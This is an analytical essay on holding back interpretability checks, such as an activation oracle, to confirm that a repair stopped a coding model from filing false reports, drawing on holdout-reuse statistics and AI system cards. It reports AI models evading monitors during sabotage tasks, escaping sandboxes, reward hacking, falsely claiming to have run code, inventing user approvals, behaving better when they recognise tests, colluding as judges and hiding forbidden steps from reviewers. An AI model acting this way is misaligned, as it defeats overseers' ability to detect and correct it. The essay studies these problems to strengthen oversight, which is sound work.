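Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a strategy of catching misalignment and correcting course. It compares the safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Unlike those bumpers, a held-out method becomes less useful as a check with repeated use.

The company should therefore decide before the check what it will do if the candidate fails, and it has roughly three choices. One is to discard the failed candidate, return to the unrepaired model and try the next repair on a list written beforehand. This keeps the oracle in reserve, but the company has to ignore anything else the oracle could have shown about the failure.

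It can also show the oracle's results to the engineer, who may learn exactly what the repair missed. From then on the oracle is a diagnostic method for this problem. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) similarly recommends keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after use. A developer with plenty of data can do this many times, but the engineer, with perhaps three distinct methods left after her probe, can do it only once or twice.

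The company can instead stop trying to repair the model and either withhold it or limit what it may do. It should decide in advance how many failures will trigger this, because even after many failures someone will probably have a promising idea for another repair.

### Seven attempts

MacDermott's argument seems to allow an unlimited number of attempts. If each repair is an independent draw, and the engineer knows what share of repairs work, a pass on the seventh attempt is as strong evidence of repair as a pass on the first. Suppose she knows that 25 per cent of repairs work, and that the oracle passes 90 per cent of repaired models and 10 per cent of models that still lie. A model that passes then has a 75 per cent chance of having been repaired, however many others failed before it.

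The trouble is that she doesn't know the 25 per cent. If none of her repairs works, each attempt still has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of seven passes is:

1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

So she would be slightly more likely than not to end up with a clean result and a model that lies.

Each failure should also lower her estimate of the share of repairs that work. Suppose she at first thinks it equally likely that half of her repairs would work or that none would, which gives the same 25 per cent average.

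| Attempt | Chance of at least one pass by now, if no repair works | Her estimate of the share of repairs that work, if every earlier attempt failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 5 | 41% | 4% |
| 7 | 52% | 1% |

A model that passes on the first attempt is 75 per cent likely to have been repaired, as before, but one that first passes on the seventh is only 12 per cent likely to have been. The final team should therefore report the number of attempts along with the result, and the company should count any attempts it quietly abandoned.

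The 52 per cent figure assumes that the oracle's misses are independent across attempts. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the oracle cannot detect this kind of lying, and otherwise it always does, then seven attempts carry the same 10 per cent risk as one. The risk could also exceed 52 per cent if what the engineer learns from each failure helps her get past the oracle, even unintentionally.

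### How much a result gives away

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how to measure this kind of leak for ordinary test sets. Suppose an analyst's next hypothesis would have probability β of passing by luck if she had chosen it without seeing any results. If everything she has learned from the test set fits into *k* bits, she could have learned at most 2ᵏ different things, so the probability is now at most 2ᵏ × β.

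This gives a reason for the "pass or fail" rule. If the engineer stops at the first pass, then all she can know before her seventh attempt is that the first six failed. No other history leads to a seventh attempt, so she can't have used the results to pick a lucky candidate. The chance that any of seven bad candidates passes by luck is then at most seven times β, or 70 per cent when β is 10 per cent. If the attempts are independent, the chance is 52 per cent.

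If the final team instead sends her a list showing which of 100 sessions looked suspicious, she receives up to 100 bits, and 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits. The ceiling then rules out nothing, so the argument no longer protects her, though she won't necessarily get past the oracle. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a test set that returns only yes-or-no answers, for scientists who explore one set of data freely and confirm their findings on another.

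### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues also designed Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets an analyst use one test set for a great many questions. She might ask for the error rate of her latest spam filter. The algorithm calculates it on both the training emails and the held-out emails. If the two rates differ by less than a small threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, it returns the training rate, which she could have worked out herself. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate, again with noise, and takes one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops returning results.

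The guarantee is that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value for the whole population of emails. The number of held-out examples this needs grows roughly as:

ln(m/β) / τ² × √B

Here *m* is the number of questions, τ is the largest error allowed in any answer, β is the probability of exceeding it, and *B* is the budget, which limits how often the analyst may overfit. Because *m* appears only inside a logarithm, asking a thousand times as many questions requires few extra examples. Overfitting a hundred times as often requires about ten times as many examples. An analyst whose hypotheses mostly hold up can therefore keep asking questions almost indefinitely.

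Competitions have a similar problem, because contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see their score each time. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise shows the previous best again. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.1 the displayed score can improve at most about ten times, and even a contestant who submits thousands of entries learns very little about the hidden labels.

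The Ladder's error grows no faster than the cube root of log(k)/n, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of test examples. The competition site Kaggle limited how often people could submit and rounded the scores it displayed, and with that method the error can grow with the square root of *k*. Blum and Hardt also wrote an attack to inflate scores, which quickly made Kaggle's leaderboard inaccurate but hardly moved the Ladder's. In a real competition where contestants had overfitted very little, the two leaderboards were almost the same.

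The engineer could use the Ladder to compare candidate repairs. She would learn from the lens only whether a candidate was clearly better than the best so far, not its exact score. This would give her less opportunity to chase small, accidental improvements.

### What happened to public test sets

Theory suggested that researchers should have overfitted to their shared test sets long ago. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for this overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle scores each entry on two sets of test examples. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores, which determine the winners, stay hidden until the end. If contestants had overfitted to the public set, their private scores would be worse than their public ones.

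Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in most of the competitions they studied. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy and had at least 1,000 submissions each. Public and private scores matched closely across submissions in all but one, where the organisers had not divided the examples at random. Even among the best entries, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers concluded that contestants could make real progress more easily than they could overfit substantially.

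Other evidence agrees, with some qualifications. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that models ranked in almost the same order on new images as on the heavily reused ImageNet benchmark. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which studied automatic searches for the best training settings, found no overtuning in about 60 per cent of the runs and some in the rest.

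This supports Amodei's view that people adjusting a model by hand overfit far more slowly than training does. It also fits Nanda's condition for training on internals, which is that behaving well should be easier to learn than defeating the probe. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for repairs, where hiding the lying may be easier to learn than stopping it.

### Why one verdict on one model is different

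Kaggle's test sets were usually large. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that the error from a test set of *N* examples shrinks as 1/√*N*, and that *N* in machine learning is typically at least ten thousand. That rate applies to models designed without looking at the test set, but a large *N* also makes reuse less harmful, as the formula for Thresholdout shows.

The engineer may have 10,000 coding sessions, but they all come from one model. Two of the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues found are a better guide to her situation. One competition had a public test set of only 90 examples. The other had about 4,000, but they were brain recordings from just seven people, so contestants were closer to having seven examples than 4,000. If the oracle can't detect this model's way of lying, it will probably miss the lies in most of the 10,000 sessions, and testing more of them won't reveal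 the problem.

Estimating how often the oracle misses lying models requires a sample of flawed models. Dwork and colleagues derive a simple version of their guarantee in which, if the analyst seldom overfits, the chance of an estimate being wrong by more than τ is at most 2e^(−τ²n), where n is the sample size. For the 56 AuditBench models and an error of ten percentage points, this bound is 1.14, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5 per cent would take about 370 independent flawed models, and the 56 are not independent.

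More models would solve only the problem of sample size. The reusable holdout and the Ladder both assume that the examples are a random sample of the population the developer cares about. The sessions in a final check cover only what the team thought to test, and the model may behave differently with real customers.

The guarantees would also cover the oracle's score rather than the coding model's honesty. For the spam filter, a low error rate on labelled emails is the goal, or very near it. For the coding model, the same mathematics would show that the oracle's average score on 10,000 sessions is close to its average over all such sessions. It wouldn't show that a low score means the model is honest, since that depends on whether the repair has changed what the oracle can detect.

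The practical advice to reveal as little as possible and to count every use also applies to repairs, but the numbers that go with it for ordinary test sets do not.

### When to look

The Aether researchers noticed that when a proxy got worse during training, it usually did so gradually. If a developer runs her reserved method only at the end, it may have stopped working by then. She has a better chance of catching the decline if she runs it several times during training and is ready to abandon the training. But the researchers add that this easily turns into choosing whatever the method doesn't flag, which is what she reserved it to avoid.

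How she uses the extra looks makes a large difference. Suppose she looks five times, and the oracle misses 10 per cent of lying models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest ones. If she trains until the first pass, a model that never stopped lying has up to a 41 per cent chance of getting through. If she releases the model only when all five looks are clean, the extra looks can't raise a lying model's chance of getting through, but an honest one has a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Both figures assume the looks are independent. The real ones would be lower, because a model changes little between neighbouring checkpoints. Requiring every look to be clean is safer, provided she doesn't respond to an alarm by adjusting the training until the alarm stops.

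She can avoid part of the problem by saving a copy of the model at regular intervals and having the final team run the oracle on the copies only after the repair is finished, when the results can no longer influence it. A sudden drop in the oracle's score would be easier to interpret if the coding model stopped filing false reports at the same point, and more worrying if the false reports continued. The drawback is that the company may not learn until the last week that the previous ten were wasted. That is tolerable for a short retraining run, but much less so for the main training of a large model.

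The team can also test the oracle during training without testing the candidate. It makes flawed copies from an intermediate version, as it does for the positive controls, and tells the engineer only if the oracle can no longer detect them. If she then changes the training so that the oracle can detect them again, she is selecting for a model in which the oracle can detect known lying, not for one that gets a clean result from the oracle. She could still overfit to the particular lies the team planted, so the team should save a few kinds of flawed copy for the end.

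## What do AI developers hold back at present?

AI developers make only some of their practices public, and most of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic and OpenAI say they keep the chain of thought away from the graders used in training, and Anthropic also keeps certain tests separate. Anthropic runs interpretability methods before it releases a model, but it describes using them to investigate suspicious behaviour, not to confirm repairs.

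### Keeping graders away from the chain of thought

An automated grader that can read the chain of thought may give the model a lower score for reasoning that looks bad, which is the kind of pressure Baker and colleagues warned about.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, refers to a "practice of refraining from training on the model's chain of thought". However, Anthropic has disclosed that training graders were accidentally given chains of thought, and Redwood Research argued that this had happened repeatedly and showed inadequate processes. Such exposure may do no harm, since a grader that only runs tests on the model's code gives the same score whatever the chain of thought contains. But a language model used as a grader could be influenced by the reasoning even if it wasn't told to consider it. After such an accident, the developer would need something like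 positive controls to find out whether the chain of thought still works as a check.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. It also said that the monitorability of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had fallen, which means that someone reading the model's reasoning is less likely to notice misbehaviour. Both statements can be true, because Drori and colleagues found that penalising only the answers can remove information from the reasoning, and a more capable model may also need to write less down. Whatever the cause, a chain of thought from Astra that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of a successful repair than one from a model that is easier to monitor.

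A rule about graders also does not cover other kinds of training. In deliberative alignment, an OpenAI technique, a copy of the model reasons about the relevant safety rules, and the company trains the model to imitate the copy's reasoning and answers. No grader penalises the chain of thought at that stage, but the training still shapes it. Schoen complained in his exchange with Nanda that OpenAI uses the technique without showing that it avoids hidden misbehaviour.

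Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two sets of safeguards, has more direct measurements. Researchers gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without alerting a monitor. The model completed the side task undetected in 16 to 17 per cent of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in about 25 per cent when the monitor saw only the rest of the output. Access to the reasoning therefore reduced undetected sabotage by only about a third.

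In a second test, on real Linux machines, the monitor could always read the reasoning. The model escaped detection in about 22 per cent of attempts without extended reasoning and 13 per cent with it. Even when a prompt limited the model to one short sentence per turn, it completed the side task about half the time. The same is probably true of the coding model's false reports. Both tests measure ability, because the researchers told the model to hide the side task and searched for the prompts that made it best at hiding. Anthropic treats the results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

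Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward doesn't make it a held-out method in the stronger sense either. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model read transcripts and mark those in which Mythos reasoned about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Mythos did this in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. If a developer changes training because of such a finding, it is using the chain of thought as a diagnostic method.

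It is harder to establish what Google DeepMind does. Nanda, who works there, doubted that any company would soon use model internals in its main training runs, because rebuilding the software would be so much trouble, but he was speaking only for himself. A commenter replied that the changes would take a few days at most. If the commenter is right, a company could easily adopt the technique once it decided to, so Nanda's prediction gives less assurance than a stated policy would.

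### Tests that Anthropic keeps separate

Anthropic says that none of the evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 assessment, except where marked, use the same tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs as training. The assessment includes methods that read the model's internals, so this statement, taken literally, covers interpretability too. That would fit Amodei's recommendation against training on interpretability outputs. But it only concerns overlap with training, so it matches only the weaker version of the proposal.

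Anthropic also ran its tests throughout post-training, the stage after a model has learned from its main body of text, and reported results for early and final versions. Repeated testing lets developers catch problems while they can still fix them, but it also makes the tests more like a validation set than like the 1,000 emails that the engineer scored once.

In one case from this period, some training environments in which the model operated a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in held-out environments, which showed that the habit had spread beyond the tasks where the model learned it. Anthropic audited every environment of this type and removed the affected ones from future training runs. Because this repair applies to later models, only tests on those models can show whether it worked.

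Outside testers provide a more independent check because they design their own tests. One group of testers let the model submit code to a compiler that ran outside the model's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The group then searched its older records and found that the model's predecessor had done the same.

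Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity, but acknowledged that outside evaluators, not its own tests, had caught this and other recent cases. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It based this change on how models had behaved rather than on interpretability findings.

### What Anthropic did with its interpretability tools

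For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had an AI investigator review transcripts using a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The investigator looked for places where the model's internal representations differed from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups.

One of the examples closely resembles the case of the coding model. In a session with no tools for running code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and offered two strategies. In its testing notes, it reported that one of them "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had run nothing. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". A reader could tell from the transcript that the claim was false, but the autoencoder added evidence that the model represented it as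 false, which helps a developer distinguish a lie from a mistake.

Other patterns included taking an unauthorised action while apparently believing the situation was a test, and claiming a user had approved something they had not. Sometimes the model reasoned at length about a harmful action after its activations suggested it had already decided to take it.

This is diagnostic work, and two choices make it unsuitable for confirming a repair. The first is that Anthropic used transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. If the monitoring misses 30 per cent of the sessions in which a model lies, the autoencoder never examines those sessions, so the two methods together miss at least 30 per cent, however good the autoencoder is.

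The other is the version of the model, since all the activations came from an early snapshot and training continued afterwards. Anthropic reports that the finished model makes false claims about completing tasks less often than earlier models did, but it measured this through behaviour. To check that improvement with the autoencoder, researchers would have to run it on the finished model, including on sessions that looked innocent. Ideally they would not have used it on the early version at all.

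Another weakness is that Claude models do much of the checking. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an online critique of an earlier card, points out that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. For Mythos 5.1, Claude models investigated the transcripts and grouped the findings, and Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the alignment assessment. Anthropic tested for one form of this bias and found that Mythos 5.1 graded bad transcripts only 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude had written them. This result is reassuring about favouritism, but it doesn't show whether the models overlook the same problems.

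### Does the evidence from interpretability carry any weight?

In February 2026, when the use of interpretability in system cards was very new, Nanda wrote that he considered the interpretability in Anthropic's cards experimental and that the safety conclusions didn't depend on it. The practice has since become more routine. According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing, involving interpretability researchers, before it made the model available in its internal agentic tools. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive, which would have been hard to establish from behaviour alone.

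Nanda's other point still seems to be right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. It gives four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment, the details of how the company trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability is one part of the alignment assessment. The four may not be independent, because a blind spot in the assessments of earlier models would make those models look better aligned than they were.

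When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it kept its rating of the misalignment risk at low and referred readers to the August argument (*System Card*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic considered the support from the alignment assessment weaker for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, because they are more capable. Anthropic kept its conclusion because it judged the other evidence more than sufficient. If Anthropic can keep its conclusion when the whole assessment gives weaker support, the conclusion can't depend much on the interpretability within that assessment.

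Mowshowitz largely accepts the conclusion for now, but he worries that updating an old argument for each new model makes it easy to excuse every small change and to keep the argument after it has stopped being credible. Findings from the autoencoder could be excused in the same way. Anthropic judged that none of the patterns in Mythos 5.1 indicated a significant misalignment concern, and described them in part as consistent with earlier models. Setting the criteria for failure in advance, as the coding model's final team does, would guard against this.

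The November models also provide a case in which a reserved interpretability method might have been useful. Anthropic tested them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

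That looks like a successful repair. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, except Fable 5.2, which is the same model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may have become less willing to break out, or better at recognising staged opportunities to escape.

Suspicion probably isn't the whole explanation, because Opus 5.5 was less often suspicious but had almost the same escape rate, 3.3 per cent. Researchers could look for further evidence by reducing the model's internal representation of being tested and running the scenarios again, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This would be a held-out check only if they kept the technique out of whatever training had lowered the escape rate. Help Net Security lists interpretability among the kinds of evidence Anthropic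 used, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing, but doesn't attribute the result to any one of them.

### Ten repairs and a held-out benchmark

The clearest example of holding something back is a research study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). It tested whether AI agents could repair ten known failures in small open models, most with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on a single processor, and saw the scores before proposing the next.

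The agents optimised three to five benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the distance from the original score to a perfect score a method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.88 has closed 80 per cent of the gap. The researchers combined these fractions across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the appropriate root. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent but the geometric mean is zero. The agents therefore couldn't score well by fixing one benchmark and neglecting another. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

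| Failure | Methods tried | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

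These scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the best of many attempts on the same benchmarks. To prepare for this, they used the operating system to block the agents' access to another benchmark for each failure. The agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten of these hidden benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen method with Petri, the automated auditing tool. They say that the hidden benchmark had become a validation set and that Petri was now the test, because they selected nothing on it. The engineer could do the same, using her second-best method to choose between candidate repairs as long as she keeps another method unused. The chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had trained.

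For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best methods did better, but only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score, which they could do more than a hundred times.

The researchers also monitored 1,601 runs for cheating and excluded the 2.4 per cent, or about 38, in which they detected it. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which is a smaller version of the problem with the engineer's seven attempts. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark or concealed a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their code. To make it harder to rationalise results, the researchers required each agent to write a description of its method before training, and froze the description.

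The hidden benchmarks and Petri can show that a repair extends to new questions and longer conversations, which is a real advance on scoring it with the benchmarks that guided it. But both measure behaviour, so they can't show whether a model has learned to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test. That is a minor worry for a model with 2 billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 use the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, that version scored close to the released model on the same ten failures.

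The researchers could have held back an interpretability method as well as the benchmarks. For example, they could have run an activation oracle on each model before and after training, without showing the agents its output, and compared its results with the hidden benchmark scores. Because the agents produced many failed and partly successful repairs as well as the ten best ones, the comparison would have shown how often the oracle passed a repair that had not worked.

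## What does a clean result justify?

Suppose the final team chose the oracle, the sessions and the threshold before the repair, and confirmed that the oracle could detect lying in the unrepaired coding model. It then ran the oracle once on the repaired model and found no sign of lying. The company wants to know how likely it is that the model still lies.

### The odds after one pass, and after two

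Suppose half of repairs fail. The oracle passes 30 per cent of models that still lie and 95 per cent of honest ones. Of 200 repaired models, it would pass 30 of the 100 that still lie and 95 of the 100 that are honest. So 30 of the 125 models that pass, or 24 per cent, would still lie.

A second reserved method with the same rates lowers the 24 per cent, but by less if it tends to miss the same cases as the oracle.

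| Evidence | Chance that the repair failed |
|---|---|
| No check yet | 50% |
| The oracle passes the model | 24% |
| Both methods pass it, and their errors are independent | 9% |
| Both pass it, and the second misses 60% of the lying models the oracle missed | 17% |
| Both pass it, and their errors are always the same | 24% |
| The oracle passes it, but the repair raised its miss rate to 80% | 46% |

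In the last row, a clean result barely changes the chance of failure. The oracle gives the same result here as in the 24 per cent case, so the team can't use the result to tell the two cases apart.

### Which number matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Lower value | Chance of failure after a pass | Higher value | Chance of failure after a pass |
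|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the repair failed, before the check | 20% | 7% | 80% | 56% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% | 80% | 46% |
| Share of honest models that pass | 70% | 30% | 99% | 23% |

The miss rate is the most important number for judging a clean result, because it largely determines how much the oracle adds to what the company already believed, and a repair can raise the rate without anyone noticing. The chance of failure before the check has the largest effect over these ranges, but it describes what the company believed without the oracle. The share of honest models that pass matters little here.

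A clean result also gives some evidence about the oracle's miss rate. Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that the oracle still misses 30 per cent of lying models and that the repair has raised this to 80 per cent. After a pass, the chance that the repair failed is 37 per cent. The chance that the repair damaged the oracle rises from 50 to 58 per cent, because a damaged oracle passes more models.

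Nobody has measured any of these inputs well for the most capable models. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring a success rate for repairs, but they used small models and measured how much of a gap each repair closed rather than how many repairs worked. AuditBench gives miss rates, but for models that nobody had tried to repair. Treutlein and colleagues tested for false alarms on two harmless models and got none, which at 95 per cent confidence rules out only false alarm rates above about 78 per cent. The overlap between methods is the least studied input.

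If the engineer can only put the chance of failure before the check between 20 and 80 per cent, and the miss rate between 10 and 80 per cent, the chance of failure after a pass is between 3 and 77 per cent.

### Five ways to pass while still lying

The miss rate combines several different causes, and each calls for its own further test.

| Why a model that still lies might pass | Further test | Result that would expose it |
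|---|---|---|
| It lies only in situations the team didn't test | Sessions that look like the tasks where it learned to lie | The false reports return |
| It recognises the test | The same sessions, with its internal representation of being tested reduced | False reports increase by more than they do in an honest model treated the same way |
| The repair changed how it represents lying | Sessions in which the team tells it to file a false report | The oracle doesn't detect the lie |
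| The oracle looked for the wrong concept | Open-ended questions, or a method that needs no hypothesis, such as a lens | Signs of a problem that the team's questions didn't cover |
| The oracle is too weak | Flawed copies of the repaired model | The oracle misses too many of them |

Researchers have documented the first two causes in repairs that seemed to work.

### Repairs that worked only in the tested situations

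In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code could start praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested three common remedies.

In one test of further training as a repair, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to answer inside a Python template, which resembled the insecure code examples, 0.41 per cent of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template.

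This repair mostly worked, given that the original study had found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent with coding cues. But the remaining misalignment would be easy to miss, because a tester using the right template would need about 730 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one misaligned answer.

Mixing the bad data with good data hid much more misalignment. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training data, GPT-4o looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 22 per cent of the time with the template. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

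The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples so that the bad behaviour looks requested and the model doesn't adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues used it on a dataset whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Models trained without the instruction gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Models trained with it almost never did, unless the researchers put the instruction back in the prompt, in which case they nearly always did. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in some models.

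These were small fine-tuning experiments without reinforcement learning, and the problem shrank when the training data included written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues describe two earlier studies that found something similar in other settings.

In its 2024 research on sleeper agents, Anthropic showed that behaviour planted in a model and set off by a trigger could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them. Anthropic also built a simple probe that could pick out the prompts that would set off the sabotage. The trigger was the year 2024, so a team that ran the probe only on prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing.

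The other study, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, is closer to the case of the coding model. It examined models that had learned to reward hack in a realistic training set-up and had become more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks instead of just answering.

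Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who doesn't know the misaligned training data is unlikely to guess which cues bring the behaviour back, and that searching every possible cue may be impractical. Unlike an outside tester without access to the training data, the coding model's developer can look up the tasks in which false reports earned reward and build the final sessions from them, copying their format as well as their subject.

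### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises two cases. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming in AI models, found that models often mentioned the evaluation in their chain of thought. When the researchers intervened to remove this awareness, misbehaviour reliably increased. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its activations related to being tested.

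The summary concludes that the improvements seemed to come from awareness of the test and not from genuine alignment, which goes further than the evidence it cites. An increase in bad behaviour shows that awareness accounted for some of the good behaviour, and the size of the increase would show how much. Changing a model's activations can also disrupt it in other ways. For example, AuditBench models steered towards honesty confessed to faults they didn't have. The engineer should therefore make the same change to a model she has good reason to trust, and count only the difference between the two models' increases.

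The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentioned a test without prompting and by asking it to distinguish test transcripts from real ones. The researchers point out that a test can still represent real use fairly when the model is suspicious. If the task itself causes the suspicion and customers give the model the same tasks, it will be about as suspicious in real use. The coding model's final sessions should therefore come from real customer requests where possible.

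*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a warning that a probe for test awareness may be responding to the format of the prompt rather than to awareness itself. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often. The final team should likewise be able to report that the check was inconclusive, or the company will be tempted to count a doubtful result as a pass.

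More behavioural tests of the same kind don't help much. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a model might depend on cues from the test because it is fragile in unfamiliar situations, or because it pursues different aims when nobody is testing it. Both kinds of model behave identically in the tests, and any consistent difference between tests and real use, such as the structure of the prompts, is enough to create this problem. A method that reads activations could tell them apart only if their activations differ during the tests.

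### When the method is at fault

If the repair has changed how the model represents lying, the oracle may no longer recognise a lie. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) discusses a similar problem in archaeology, where someone who doubts a technique for dating artefacts can try it on artefacts with dates carved into them. The quickest equivalent for an engineer is to tell the repaired model to file a false report and see whether the oracle detects the lie. If it doesn't, the clean result is very weak evidence that the repair worked. Detecting the lie is only mildly reassuring, because a model may represent a lie it was told to write differently from one of its own.

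The oracle may also work properly but test for the wrong thing. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2025) describes a model that FAR.AI researchers trained to insert the word "incidentally" into every answer about physics and to deny having a hidden goal. The model kept denying it even when told it faced decommissioning, and admitted it only when given a password. A lie detector run on the physics answers would have nothing to find, because inserting a word isn't a lie. The denial is a lie, so the team would have to ask the model about hidden goals and run the detector on its reply.

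FAR.AI suggests asking the model more generally whether it answered as a fully informed user would expect. The researchers would write "yes" as the model's reply and check whether a lie detector flags it. They say it is still an open question whether detectors can work on words the model didn't choose.

An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines, so it might collude with that model. FAR.AI trained another model to judge whether answers were safe. It was accurate on nearly everything, but it always approved its own answers about biological weapons, even when challenged, although nothing in the prompt identified those answers as its own. FAR.AI created this flaw on purpose, so the example shows only that such collusion is possible. To check for it, the team could build a second oracle from a version of the coding model that had not yet learned to lie, and see whether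 the two agree.

The team's next step should depend on which of these causes is most likely. Suppose that the oracle misses 30 per cent of failed repairs, for two reasons. In 18 per cent of failed repairs, the model doesn't lie in the team's sessions, because they are the wrong sessions or because it recognises the test. In another 12 per cent, the oracle itself is at fault. A different method run on the same sessions can at best catch that 12 per cent, and even then a second pass leaves a 17 per cent chance that the repair failed. This is one way the 60 per cent overlap in the earlier table could arise. If the team instead keeps the oracle and finds sessions that bring out all the hidden lying, a second pass leaves a 12 per cent chance that the repair failed.

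### Why a failure usually tells more than a pass

In the same example, the oracle flags 70 per cent of models that still lie and 5 per cent of honest ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the repair failed by 14, raising the probability from 50 to 93 per cent. A pass divides the odds by only about 3.2. A flag is stronger evidence than a pass because the oracle is less likely to flag an honest model than to miss a lying one.

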